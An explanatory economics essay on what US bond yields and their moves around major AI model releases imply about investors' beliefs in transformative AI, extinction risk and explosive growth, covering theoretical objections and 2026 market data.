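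In March 2026, when Halperin gave that interview, the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in more than twenty years but still within its historical range. Halperin thought investors were not very confident that explosive growth was coming. But the dilemma depends on the formula holding for AI, and other economists have since built models in which AI speeds up growth and lowers interest rates, including one whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026).

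## Could interest rates stay low with transformative AI on the way?

Chow and colleagues' argument depends on lenders expecting an extra dollar to be worth much less to them later, because they will be either rich or dead. Economists have suggested several reasons why lenders might not expect that, but most apply only to the case where AI makes lenders rich, so a belief in extinction should still raise rates.

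### Saving in case it goes badly

In the basic formula, uncertainty lowers the real rate by ½*γ*²*σ*². We can therefore calculate how uncertain people would have to be for faster expected growth to leave rates unchanged:

*σ* = √(2 × extra growth / *γ*)

| Expected growth rises from 2% to | *γ* | Yearly swings in growth needed to cancel the effect | Equivalent uncertainty about average growth over 30 years |
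|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 24 points | 4.5 points |
| 5% | 2 | 17 points | 3.2 points |
| 30% | 1 | 75 points | 14 points |
| 30% | 2 | 53 points | 10 points |

Growth normally varies by about 2 points, so yearly swings this large would be extraordinary. But people can be very unsure about the next thirty years without expecting any single year to be extreme, if they don't know whether AI will bring a long boom or a long decline. For a thirty-year bond, that uncertainty matters as much as large yearly swings, because it leaves people just as unsure how rich they will be when the bond pays out.

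An uncertainty of 3 or 4 percentage points about average growth doesn't seem unreasonable, so precautionary saving could plausibly keep interest rates low even if people expect 5% growth. This is much less plausible if they expect 30%. People save more to guard against bad outcomes, and for this saving to offset the effect of 30% expected growth on interest rates, they have to allow for outcomes in which they survive on less than a thousandth of what they consume today. At 5%, the outcomes that matter most are ones in which they end up about a quarter poorer.

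Rates also depend on what investors expect if transformative AI doesn't arrive. Suppose they see a 10% chance that it arrives within thirty years and makes an extra dollar worthless, and otherwise expect 2% growth. With *γ* at 1, the thirty-year rate rises from 3% to about 3.35%. If they also see a 12% chance of thirty years without growth, the rate falls back to 3%. Even a 50% chance of transformative AI would raise the rate to only 3.3% if investors were sure that the alternative was stagnation. Few people are that pessimistic, but a 12% chance of stagnation isn't an extreme belief, and it could cancel out the effect on rates of a modest expectation that AI will bring either extinction or riches.

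Growth that comes in rare jumps raises interest rates less than its average suggests. Wachter and Wachter's model has about a 4% chance of an AI boom each year in the long run, and expected growth is about 7% a year. Yet the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point, while the extra return investors require for owning shares rises by about three points. In most years no boom comes, so someone who lends for a year will probably be no richer at the end of it. Even if a boom made an extra dollar worthless, a 4% chance of one could add only about four points to the rate. The rise in the model is smaller largely because people in it dislike risk more than they dislike uneven consumption, which strengthens precautionary saving.

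Chow and colleagues accept that risky growth could push rates down, depending on how the good and bad outcomes balance.

### Lenders who don't share in the boom

They also considered people whose own incomes are risky. In a standard version, these people save more, which lowers rates, but faster growth still raises rates by the usual amount. The effect of growth holds only if the people keenest to save can expect their incomes to rise with everyone else's.

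Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which interest rates can stay low. According to the 2026 abstract that Marginal Revolution posted, the safe interest rate falls to near zero even though AI automates most human labour and growth rises from 2% to 11%. The premium for owning shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

In the model, automation threatens the income of people who live on wages. They would like to own some of the capital that replaces them, but they can't invest in risky markets. So they put more into safe assets, in what Maresca calls a "desperate bid to preserve purchasing power" (quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*). With so many people trying to lend, the safe rate falls.

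Savers can differ widely in the interest rates they would accept. For example, suppose half of all consumption belongs to wage earners, whose consumption won't grow, and half to shareholders, whose consumption will grow by 22%. Total consumption then grows by 11%. With impatience at 1% and *γ* at 1, the basic formula gives a real rate of 12% for the average person. But wage earners would lend at any rate above 1%, and shareholders would borrow at any rate below 23%.

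Shareholders could push the rate back up by borrowing the wage earners' savings at almost no interest and buying more shares, but either they can't borrow enough or they consider it too risky. By a textbook rule, investors whose consumption moves one-for-one with their shares require a premium of *γσ*², where *σ* is now the yearly variation in share returns. If returns vary by 20 percentage points a year, a premium of 20 points requires a *γ* of 5, the top of the range that Chow and colleagues cite. If they vary by 32 points, a *γ* of 2 is enough. Borrowing to buy shares makes shareholders' returns vary more, so they might well stop borrowing long before the two groups agreed on a rate.

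The assumption about wage earners is also too strong, because many workers own shares through their pensions. If they could easily buy more, or expected the government to tax AI profits and distribute the revenue, they would have less reason to buy so many bonds. Chen's households are less restricted, since they can buy listed AI shares, though not stakes in private AI companies.

PIMCO, a large bond investor, argues that workers who fear losing their jobs may save more and push long-run interest rates down, even if AI raises growth. It contrasts this with the late 1990s, when new technology mostly made workers more productive and incomes rose widely.

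Maresca's abstract reports that the effect on yields is "negative and muted for all maturities", which may be its most important result for anyone trying to infer beliefs from today's bonds. Long-term rates would therefore barely move even if investors were confident that AI will speed up growth fivefold.

### Rich people who keep saving

In Maresca's model, frightened workers hold rates down. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, gets low rates from the opposite group. Workers in this model own nothing and spend all their wages, while the owners of capital enjoy being wealthy for its own sake and save more as they get richer. AI does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners. Once the economy settles down, the interest rate is

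*R* = *ρ* / (1 + *θW*)

where *ρ* is impatience, *W* is the owners' wealth and *θ* measures how much they enjoy having it. Suppose *ρ* is 4% and *θW* is 1, which gives a rate of 2%. If the owners' wealth triples, the rate falls to 1%. (These numbers are invented, and Caballero's own are illustrative too, so the model doesn't predict how far rates would fall.)

Interest rates rise during the boom, as companies compete for money to build, and are lower only afterwards. The boom also depends on investors being too optimistic for a while, because correctly priced shares wouldn't attract enough investment for the economy to reach the richer state. If that optimism fades too soon, the economy slides back to where it began. If it fades later, share prices fall but the data centres remain, wages are higher than before, and rates are lower.

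The thirty-year rate could look unremarkable even if investors expected a building boom. If they expected short-term rates of 5% for ten years of building and 1% for the next twenty, a thirty-year bond would yield about 2.3%. A ten-year bond would yield 5%, so comparing the two would still reveal the expected boom.

Caballero's argument also gives little reason to expect low rates during explosive growth. The model produces a low rate in an economy that has made a single jump and stopped growing, and growth in the owners' consumption still raises the rate in the model's interest rate equation.

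### Racing to own the AI

More saving doesn't always lower interest rates. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that transformative AI will replace all human workers when it arrives, and that households will receive AI labour in proportion to the capital they own. Every household therefore has a reason to build up capital before then.

The paper calculates interest rates under two forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive, one based on Ajeya Cotra's forecast and the other on Metaculus's. In both, productivity growth jumps to 30% a year when it arrives.

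| Forecast | How households receive AI labour | One-year rate | Thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Equally | 3.1% | 7.2% |
| Cotra | In proportion to capital | 9.9% | 12.2% |
| Metaculus | Equally | 3.1% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus | In proportion to capital | 16.3% | 12.5% |

Without AI, both rates would be about 3%. If households receive equal shares, the model is essentially Chow and colleagues' growth case, and the one-year rate hardly changes because AI probably won't arrive within a year. An allocation that favours the rich even more strongly adds only another one to three percentage points.

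In the model, interest rates rise because people who lend money give up the claim on future AI labour that they would get by owning machinery. Suppose $100 of machinery earns $3 a year and also brings a claim on future AI labour worth $7. Nobody would lend $100 for less than $10 in interest, since they could buy the machinery instead. As households accumulate more machinery, its ordinary return falls, but the claim on AI labour keeps the interest rate high. Households gain nothing by competing for a larger share of AI labour, because they all start with the same wealth and save the same amount, so each ends up with the share it would have had anyway.

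The households save about 80% of what the economy produces, which Maresca admits is extreme. Without the race, they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years. Real people's saving and interest rates would probably both respond much less.

The result also depends on the assumption that bonds don't count towards a household's share of AI. If they did, lenders would give up nothing by lending, and the extra saving would lower interest rates along with the return on capital. This assumption explains why Maresca's two papers reach such different results. People save more in both, but in the 2025 paper they want capital, so borrowers have to offer high interest rates to get them to hold bonds instead. In the 2026 paper, wage earners can buy only bonds. Maresca says the two papers "bracket the range of theoretical possibilities", according to Blockworks.

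If the race is real, low interest rates are even stronger evidence against transformative AI than Chow and colleagues claimed. In that case, belief in the Cotra forecast would raise the thirty-year rate by nine percentage points instead of four.

### Things worth saving for

Growth lowers the value of an extra dollar because people buy what they want most first. But AI might invent things they want even more. Someone who earns $500,000 after a boom might value the next dollar as much as they did at $50,000 if it helped pay for a new treatment that added ten healthy years to their life. They would then have good reason to save for it. Chow and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by the economist Philip Trammell, which shows that new goods can keep an extra dollar valuable forever, even as consumption grows without limit. In that case, expecting a boom wouldn't raise interest rates.

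New goods would have to arrive extremely fast to keep rates low. With *γ* at 1 and growth at 30%, keeping the real rate at 3% requires new products to make a dollar about 28% more useful each year, doubling its usefulness in less than three years. Real rates have tended to rise when forecasters expected more growth, so past inventions haven't fully offset growth's effect on rates. They may have offset some of it, though. Chow and colleagues' data on inflation-linked bonds give an average *γ* of 0.56, which is also what we would see if the true *γ* were 1 and new goods cancelled a bit under half the effect.

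Caring about status could also keep rates low. If people care only about what they have compared with their neighbours, a boom that lifts everyone equally gives them no reason to save less. Chow and colleagues reply that rates would still rise as long as people also care about their absolute level of consumption.

In January 2025, Marginal Revolution published a related objection from the writer Nicholas Decker in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* Decker points out that economic growth "is not really one thing". Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and better. If AI mostly makes things better while their prices stay the same, a dollar will buy more enjoyment in future than it does now. People would then want to save more, and interest rates would fall.

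Whether that follows depends on *γ* and on how statisticians measure inflation. Suppose the quality of everything doubles while pay and shop prices stay the same. A dollar buys twice as much quality, but people who already have so much value each bit of it less. Statisticians who fully counted the improvement would record that prices had halved, so an inflation-linked bond would pay half as many dollars. (TIPS have a floor under their final payment, which this ignores.)

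| *γ* | Value of an ordinary dollar, compared with today | Value of an inflation-linked payment that was worth a dollar today |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 1.36 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Decker is right about ordinary dollars if *γ* is below 1, but the inflation-linked payment loses value in every row, so real rates should still rise. They would stay low if the statisticians missed the improvement, but then it would be missing from official growth figures too. Decker's objection therefore matters most for progress that doesn't show up in the statistics, or for the completely new goods that Trammell describes.

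Measuring real interest rates could still be a serious problem. Marginal Revolution's *How will artificial intelligence affect real interest rates?* (2023) suggests that AI might make tutoring and medical diagnosis much cheaper while other prices hardly change, and that many people may remain wary of using it for years. Different people would then face very different inflation rates, making it harder to work out the real rate from the nominal one.

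None of this matters if AI kills everyone, because new products are no use to the dead.

### Would people spend more before the end?

Critics of the extinction argument doubt that people who expect extinction would spend much more now. Some say it would be irrational, because what people did with their money makes no difference if everyone dies, so they should plan for the future in which they survive. But people can enjoy a holiday next year even if the world ends in ten years, so money spent before then isn't wasted. People who would rather spend the money on preventing the disaster also need it now, which would push interest rates up too.

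A better objection is that most people wouldn't bother to change their spending. Someone with $2 million to last 40 years, earning no interest, could spend $50,000 a year. If they learn there is a 20% chance that everyone will die ten years from now, their best plan with *γ* at 1 is to spend about $58,800 a year for ten years and $47,100 a year after that. Switching to this plan does them only as much good as an extra 0.5% of spending, or $250 a year. Plenty of people miss out on larger savings by not changing their energy supplier.

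The effect on interest rates would be much larger than you'd expect from the $250. The economy can't produce 18% more for everyone to consume, so rates have to rise until people are content to keep spending $50,000. For a loan repaid just after the danger has passed, the annual rate would have to be about 2.2 percentage points higher. If people who own half the wealth ignored the danger but still responded to interest rates, the rise would be roughly half as large.

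If nobody looked ahead, interest rates would reflect neither the risk of extinction nor the prospect of growth. Chow and colleagues argue that rates would reflect both as long as traders looked ahead, even if ordinary consumers didn't.

### Which objections do the most damage?

| Objection | Could it hide a belief in fast growth? | Could it hide a fear of extinction? | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|
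| Precautionary saving | Yes at 5% growth, probably not at 30% | A modest one | People also fear stagnation or a collapse they would survive |
| Unequal gains | Yes | Only by offsetting it | Wage earners can't buy much capital, and shareholders won't borrow enough |
| Rich savers | After the boom, but not during it | Only by offsetting it | The gains go to people who save more as they get richer, and growth then slows |
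| Race to own AI | No, it raises rates further | No | Owning capital brings a share of AI, and owning bonds doesn't |
| New goods | Yes | No | A dollar becomes more useful almost as fast as incomes grow |
| Better quality | Mostly if statistics miss it | No | Inflation figures leave out much of the improvement |
| Inertia before doom | No | Partly | Many wealthy people ignore the danger, and traders don't make up for it |

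Unequal gains are the most serious problem for the growth test, because this objection doesn't require bizarre preferences or a near-total collapse, and many people already expect AI to enrich owners more than workers. Extinction risk would still push interest rates up, since extinction would kill wage earners and shareholders alike. But if investors expected an unequal boom that lowered rates by three percentage points, and also saw a 3% chance of extinction each year, the two effects would roughly cancel and rates would look normal.

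## What do the levels of long-term interest rates imply?

Real interest rates no longer look especially low. In 2021 investors were lending to the US government for thirty years at a real yield slightly below zero, and by December 2026 they were getting 3.3%:

| Date | Real yield on thirty-year TIPS |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Slightly below zero |
| End of 2022 | 1.6% |
| February 2026 (auction) | 2.47% |
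| March 2026 | 2.75% |
| August 2026 (auction) | 2.97% |
| 3 December 2026 | 3.31% |

Enna (2026), in *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, reports that the August auction produced the highest yield for this term since October 2001, when buyers got 3.465%. That comparison covers fewer years than the dates suggest, because the Treasury stopped selling thirty-year TIPS soon after the 2001 auction and didn't start again until 2010. The August yield would probably have been a little higher if Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent hadn't announced larger purchases of long-term bonds the day before. The December figure comes from Yicai's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026).

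Yields on ordinary Treasury bonds, which include compensation for inflation, have fluctuated more. The ten-year yield reached 5.34% around 1 October, its highest since 2002, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). By 7 November it had fallen to 4.84%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026), and by 3 December it had risen to 5.07%.

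### From a yield to a probability

Recall that if a bond is worthless to its holder once transformative AI arrives, a probability *p* of arrival within *T* years adds −ln(1 − *p*)/*T* to its yearly yield. A 20% chance adds about 0.7 percentage points over thirty years and about 2.2 over ten. Someone who knew how much AI had added to a yield could therefore work backwards:

*p* = 1 − e^(−addition × *T*)

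| Points that AI adds to the yield | Chance of arrival within 10 years | Chance of arrival within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 14% |
| 1 | 10% | 26% |
| 2 | 18% | 45% |

If a thirty-year yield rises by one point, the probability investors assign to extinction can have risen from zero to at most about 26%, and to less if anything else helped push the yield up. This limit doesn't apply to belief in a boom, because a bond would probably keep some value in one. If a dollar were still worth half as much to its owner after the boom, investors would have to assign a 52% chance to the boom to produce the same rise in the yield.

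The bigger problem is that nobody can observe what yields would be if no one expected transformative AI. Here is what December's 3.31% implies under different guesses:

| Thirty-year real yield without AI | Points left for AI to explain | Implied chance within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6%, as at the end of 2022 | 1.7 | 40% |
| 2% | 1.3 | 33% |
| 2.5% | 0.8 | 22% |
| 3%, from the basic formula with ordinary growth | 0.3 | 9% |
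| 3.465%, as in October 2001 | None | 0% |

All of these baselines are defensible. Hardly any investor was thinking about transformative AI in 2001, yet thirty-year TIPS yielded more then than they do now. The true baseline could also be below 1.6%, which would put the implied chance above 40%. This could be the case if, for example, workers who fear losing their jobs to AI are saving more.

Ten-year bond yields are stronger evidence, because investors' belief in a given chance of extinction raises the yield more when the period is shorter. Ten-year TIPS paid 2.93% on 3 December. Even if investors would have accepted −1% without AI risk, roughly what they got in 2021, AI would have added only 3.9 percentage points to the yield, which implies a 33% chance of extinction within ten years. If they would have required a more ordinary 2%, the implied chance would be 9%.

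### War, inflation and the Federal Reserve

To estimate how much AI has added to yields, we have to know what else pushed them up. Enna mostly blames the inflation shock from the war in Iran, along with heavy government and corporate borrowing. *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Deutsche Bank analysts, who noted that oil prices had risen by about 73% in 2026 and expected American inflation to rise from 2.4% in January to 3.6% in September.

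But investors barely changed their view of long-run inflation. The usual measure of expected inflation is the gap between the yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS of the same length. Morningstar (2026) found in September that the thirty-year gap had stayed close to 2.3% for five years, so the whole rise in yields since 2021 was in real yields. Phillips found much the same over the month to late September, when the five-year Treasury yield rose by 0.72 percentage points, of which 0.66 was real. By 3 December the thirty-year gap had narrowed to about 2.1%.

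War and inflation can still raise real yields if investors expect the Federal Reserve to respond with higher short-term rates. Morningstar thinks expectations of Fed policy led the rise in 2026. Between the start of the year and 8 September, investors raised their forecast of the Fed's rate in early 2027 by about a percentage point. The five-year yield rose by 0.8 points over the same period, and the thirty-year yield by only 0.4. New beliefs about the distant future should have moved the thirty-year yield at least as much as the five-year yield. PIMCO's *AI financing needs do not override cyclical drivers of yield* also attributes the rise since late February far more to changing expectations of Fed policy than to AI.

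The yields implied for periods starting five or more years from now also rose by 0.4 percentage points, so a temporary fight against inflation doesn't explain the whole rise in rates. Morningstar takes this as a sign that investors expect the Fed's rate to settle at a higher level, partly because of AI investment.

Real yields can rise because investors expect stronger growth, but also because they expect tighter Fed policy or want more compensation for risk. A rise alone therefore does not show that investors expect stronger growth, although Phillips describes that as the common interpretation.

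### A premium found by subtraction

That compensation is hard to measure. In *Why have far-forward nominal Treasury rates increased so much*, Federal Reserve economists Covitz and Engstrom (2026) tried to isolate it by studying the interest rate for a one-year loan that starts nine years from now. Bond prices imply this rate. If nine-year bonds yield 4% and ten-year bonds yield 4.1%, the tenth year has to pay about 5% (10 × 4.1 − 9 × 4). A rate that far ahead should depend very little on what the Fed does next year.

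They divided it into four parts:

| Part of the rate | How they estimated it | Change over the past few years |
|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation | Mainly surveys of forecasters | Little |
| Premium for inflation risk | The gap between ordinary and inflation-linked rates, minus expected inflation | Little, and close to zero |
| Expected real short-term rate | The median of a survey, a statistical trend and an economic model | Probably a small rise |
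| Premium for real interest rate risk | Whatever is left | Up about 2 points |

Covitz and Engstrom suggest two reasons for the larger premium. One is that investors have become more worried about supply shocks, such as the disruption after the pandemic, which raise inflation and weaken the economy at the same time. The Fed might then have to raise rates during a recession, which would reduce the value of long-term bonds just when their owners need the money. The other is the federal debt, which the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects to reach nearly 120% of GDP in about ten years. Covitz and Engstrom support both reasons with other data but don't estimate how much each contributed.

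Because the premium is a remainder, it also includes any error in the other three parts. The economic model estimates the real short-term rate from past data, so it could easily miss a belief that AI will speed up growth in the 2030s. If bond investors feared extinction and the surveyed forecasters didn't, the effect of that fear would also end up in the premium.

In *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) split the rise in long-term rates differently. Their r\* is the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary shocks have passed. Using four models based on TIPS prices, they estimate that it rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points between its low in 2020 or 2021 and September 2025. Covitz and Engstrom doubt that expected short-term rates rose nearly enough to explain the increase in long-term rates. The disagreement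 matters here because faster expected growth should raise expected short-term rates, while worries about federal debt could raise only the premium. So far, the answer seems to depend on the choice of model.

### Deficits or data centres?

Christensen and Rudebusch also tested whether government borrowing explains the rise in r\*. They listed 52 dates between 2020 and 2025 on which investors learned something about future deficits, including election results, surprise deals in Congress and official estimates of what bills would cost. The changes in r\* over the three days around each date added up to 0.23 points, about a fifth of the rise. They chose the dates generously, so they think this estimate is more likely to be too high than too low. Neither Fed meetings nor AI news accounted for the rest, and they call the rise "a puzzle". But investors may have grown more worried about debt gradually,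 outside these three-day windows, and this method would miss that.

Investors may also have had less bad news about the debt than the rise in the CBO's ten-year-ahead projections suggests. Morningstar compares projections for the same year, and finds that the CBO now expects debt in 2050 to be about 20% of GDP lower than it forecast in January 2020. The ten-year-ahead projection has risen by about 20% of GDP since 2020, but this compares a forecast for 2030 with one for 2035, and the CBO already expected debt to keep growing.

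Morningstar prefers a simpler explanation for the higher premium on long-term bonds: governments and AI companies are selling more of them, and central banks have stopped the purchases that held yields down for over a decade. These changes could raise yields even if nobody became more worried about a debt crisis or changed their mind about AI.

Many investors put more weight on the AI companies' share of that supply. *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reports that investors and analysts saw the surge in AI borrowing, on top of heavy government spending, as a leading cause of higher real yields. British and German ten-year real yields were also around their highest in more than a decade. One fund manager told Robertson that in Europe, defence, energy security and infrastructure mattered more than AI.

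Brooks (2026), in *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, thinks the American budget deficit is the main cause of higher yields. Brooks compared how much each part of the economy saves and borrows. Around 2000, non-financial companies invested so much in technology that they went from being net savers to net borrowers. In early 2026 they were still net savers, and the government was absorbing most of the available savings. This shows that AI companies' borrowing didn't outweigh other companies' savings, but not how much that borrowing affected yields. The figures also stop in March, and the thirty-year real yield has risen by more than half a percentage point since then.

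AI borrowing may have less effect on long-term interest rates in future. Investors are most likely to buy AI companies' bonds instead of Treasuries when the two look almost equally safe. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) points out that wider spreads are making the two less alike, and that higher borrowing costs may also discourage the companies from borrowing. However, AI companies prefer to borrow at fixed rates, while banks often use swaps to convert their fixed-rate debt to floating. A dollar of AI debt therefore leaves investors holding more long-term interest rate risk than a dollar of bank debt does.

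### How much could be expected growth?

According to The News International, strategists at the Dutch bank ING attribute about 20% of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, and most of the rest to inflation and deficits. They attribute about 70% of AI's share to expected productivity growth and 25% to AI companies' borrowing. Expected productivity growth from AI would then account for about 14% of the whole rise, and the borrowing for about 5%. The newspaper doesn't explain how ING arrived at these figures, so they are best treated as an informed guess.

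Even if ING is right, the amount is small. The thirty-year real yield rose by 0.84 points between the February auction and 3 December. If 14% of that came from expected AI growth, that is 0.12 points. That could mean investors raised their estimate of the chance of transformative AI within thirty years by three or four percentage points. With *γ* at 1, it could also mean they expect the economy to grow 0.12 points faster each year, which would not be transformative.

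Others also think the bond market reflects optimism about growth. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) quotes a JPMorgan Private Bank strategist who thinks investors may be anticipating higher productivity from AI. In *Rising Bond Yields Are Good, Actually*, Klein (2026) agrees that investors have become more confident about the economy, but gives AI a smaller role. American incomes and spending were growing by about 7% a year before adjusting for inflation, which makes a 5% yield look low. Klein thinks the recovery began with pandemic aid, followed by investment in defence and energy, before the data-centre boom added to it. As of September, the available data didn't yet show productivity accelerating as it did between 1997 and 2004.

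If Klein is right, even a rise in yields that came entirely from growth expectations could be weak evidence about AI. Investors may only have stopped expecting the stagnation that followed the 2008 financial crisis to continue.

### An AI scare that lowered yields

In mid-October 2026, investors became frightened about AI and yields fell. Bonds issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, dropped below 80 cents on the dollar, and debt that financed large data centres also lost value. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni, 2026) cites the research firm Gartner's estimate that data-centre operators need $8.5 trillion of revenue through 2030 to cover their costs and earn a healthy return, compared with projected revenue of $3.6 trillion.

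On 15 October the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points to 5.10% and the thirty-year yield by 10 to 5.43%. Two reports that week had shown higher inflation than investors expected, which would normally push yields up. Yardeni attributes the fall to investors lowering their forecasts of economic growth because they thought the AI boom might slow.

Short-term rates moved even more. Smith (2026), in *THINK Ahead*, reports that two-year swap rates, which track where investors expect the Fed's rate to go, jumped by 20 basis points after the inflation news, then gave up the whole rise within hours when the trouble at CoreWeave became public. Investors must have been changing their minds about what the Fed would do over the next two years, since beliefs about AI in the 2040s can't explain these moves.

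The scare was about whether AI companies could repay their debts, and the fall in yields fits that. Fear of extinction should have pushed yields up. Investors who sold data-centre debt may also have moved the money into safer Treasuries, which would lower Treasury yields even if nobody had revised a growth forecast.

Ordinary economic news has had effects of a similar size. *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* (Once, 2026) links the rebound around 1 December to stronger jobs data and a recovery in share prices. Three days later the yield slipped to 5.04% after official figures showed that American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, when analysts had expected them to add 92,000 (InfoQuest, *บอนด์ยีลด์ร่วง หลังสหรัฐเผยจ้างงานวูบในเดือนพ.ย*, 2026). Between the start of October and early November, the ten-year yield fell by half a percentage point. Under the formula, that would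 imply that the chance of transformative AI within ten years fell by about five percentage points, at a time when AI was advancing quickly.

### Does the 2023 argument still hold?

Chow and colleagues treated low thirty- to fifty-year real interest rates as evidence that transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that period, unless markets were badly wrong. Halperin, at least, still held this view at the time of the Mercatus Center interview in March 2026.

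Halperin attributes the rise in rates since the pandemic to inflation and the response to it. This explains short-term rates better than the rate nine years ahead, which also rose a lot. But the case against very short timelines doesn't depend on his explanation. Ten-year real yields have risen by about 1.3 points since the end of 2022. Even if AI caused the whole rise, it would correspond to only about a 12% chance of extinction within ten years, so investors still seem to reject confident predictions that the world is about to end. Yields are also far from what the basic formula predicts for an imminent growth explosion.

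The thirty-year real yield has risen from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 3.3%, so if it was evidence then against transformative AI by the early 2050s, it is weaker evidence now. Pricing in Cotra's 2020 forecast would have added at most about 2.5 percentage points to the yield at the end of 2022. Nobody knows how much of the 1.7-point rise since then is due to AI.

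## How do bond yields move when new AI models are released?

The level of bond yields is weak evidence of what investors believe about AI, but changes in yields may be better evidence. If yields jump within days of the release of a surprisingly capable AI model, investors may have learned something that matters for the whole economy. Chow and colleagues argue that news of faster AI progress should raise long-term yields, but yields seem to have fallen around most of the big releases so far.

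### Thirty release dates

Andrews and Farboodi, economists at MIT and Cornell, studied US government bonds around the releases of major models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. They chose the companies whose models most consistently rank near the top of Arena, a website where people compare answers from different AI models. The sample runs from ChatGPT to GPT-5.2 and has 31 models but only 30 release dates, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on the same day that Anthropic released its first Claude.

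The analysis covers yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it, or about six weeks on each side. A second version uses 15 days on each side. Both windows start before the release because some outsiders get early access and news could leak. The testing organisation METR, for example, had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

On average, Treasury yields fell around the releases, by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. TIPS yields fell too, so lower expected inflation can't be the whole explanation. A fall of ten basis points raises the price of a thirty-year zero-coupon bond by about 3%.

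The windows overlap a great deal, since thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days and the whole period has only about 800. Sixteen of the releases came in 2025, when an average trading day fell within roughly four windows. Andrews and Farboodi therefore model each day's change in yields as a sum. For a day three days after one release and twelve days before another, they add the usual effect of being three days after a release, the usual effect of being twelve days before one, and the effect of any other news. This works well if every release has about the same effect. They acknowledge that if GPT-4 mattered much more than Grok 2, the estimates blend the two effects.

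### Could it be chance?

Yields are always changing, so they would drift up or down around any thirty dates. Andrews and Farboodi used two main tests to check whether the fall was larger than chance would produce.

In the permutation test, a computer picks 30 trading days at random, matching the number of real releases in each calendar year, and repeats the whole calculation as if the models had come out on those days. The researchers do this 5,000 times to see how often random dates produce a change as extreme as the real ones did. The test assumes that release dates within a year are effectively random, which isn't quite right if one company's launch prompts its rivals to hurry.

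The time-shift test keeps the real release dates, including their bunching, and shifts the history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, recalculating at every step. If yields fall unusually far only when they are matched to the correct dates, luck is a less likely explanation. The test assumes that the statistical behaviour of yields stayed the same throughout. It also requires 199 trading days of data after the last release, so Andrews and Farboodi had to leave out eight releases from the second half of 2025.

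They report results for twelve yields, so there is a good chance that at least one result is a fluke. To correct for this, they compare the most extreme real change with the most extreme change in each imaginary round. The corrected p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect. With 15 days on each side, it was 0.039 in the permutation test and 0.080 in the time-shift test. With 30 days on each side, the p-values were 0.132 and 0.150, which most economists would not count as significant.

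Testing two window lengths also makes a false positive more likely. The simplest correction doubles the smaller p-value, giving about 0.08 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test. So the evidence that yields fall around releases in general is only suggestive.

### Faster or slower than expected

The results get stronger once we separate impressive releases from disappointing ones. Andrews and Farboodi made this split using the Metaculus forecast of when the first general AI system will arrive, to which more than 1,900 people have contributed. They classed a release as "faster" if the median date moved closer during the 15 trading days on either side of it, and as "slower" if the date moved further away.

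| Corrected p-value | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 releases | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 "faster" releases | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 "slower" releases | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Yields fell mainly around the releases that made forecasters expect AI sooner, but a significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other doesn't prove that the groups differ, especially when one group is smaller. Andrews and Farboodi's better test ranks the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then compares the two rankings. For ten-year TIPS over the shorter window, the correlation was 0.61, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. The corrected p-value across all the yields was 0.003. Over the longer window, the correlation dropped to 0.22 and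 the corrected p-value rose to 0.441.

If news of faster progress lowers yields, news of slower progress should raise them, but it didn't. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "slower" releases weren't really bad news. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, forecasters raised the probability by an average of 1.3 percentage points around "faster" releases, but also by 0.5 points around "slower" ones. This is weak evidence, because the forecast moved around only four of the 13 "slower" releases, and by autumn 2023 it was above 95% and had almost no room to rise.

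Yields on financially strong companies' bonds fell along with Treasury yields around "faster" releases, so their spreads barely changed. Around "slower" releases the spreads widened significantly, as if investors thought disappointing AI made companies a little more likely to default. Oracle's lenders seem to share this worry.

For most of the window, neither the S&P 500 nor the share price of Nvidia, which makes chips for several of the big AI developers, moved unusually in either group. Nvidia's shares are so volatile that a real effect would be hard to see, which may explain why a new model could move thirty-year government bonds without visibly moving Nvidia. If Nvidia's shares move by 3% on a typical day, they will typically drift by about 23% over 60 trading days. Even an average over 30 windows that didn't overlap would then vary by about four percentage points by chance.

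### What would investors have to believe?

Under the basic formula for interest rates, a fall in real yields means investors expect slower growth, are less certain about growth, or see a smaller chance of extinction or limitless abundance, either of which would make an extra dollar worthless.

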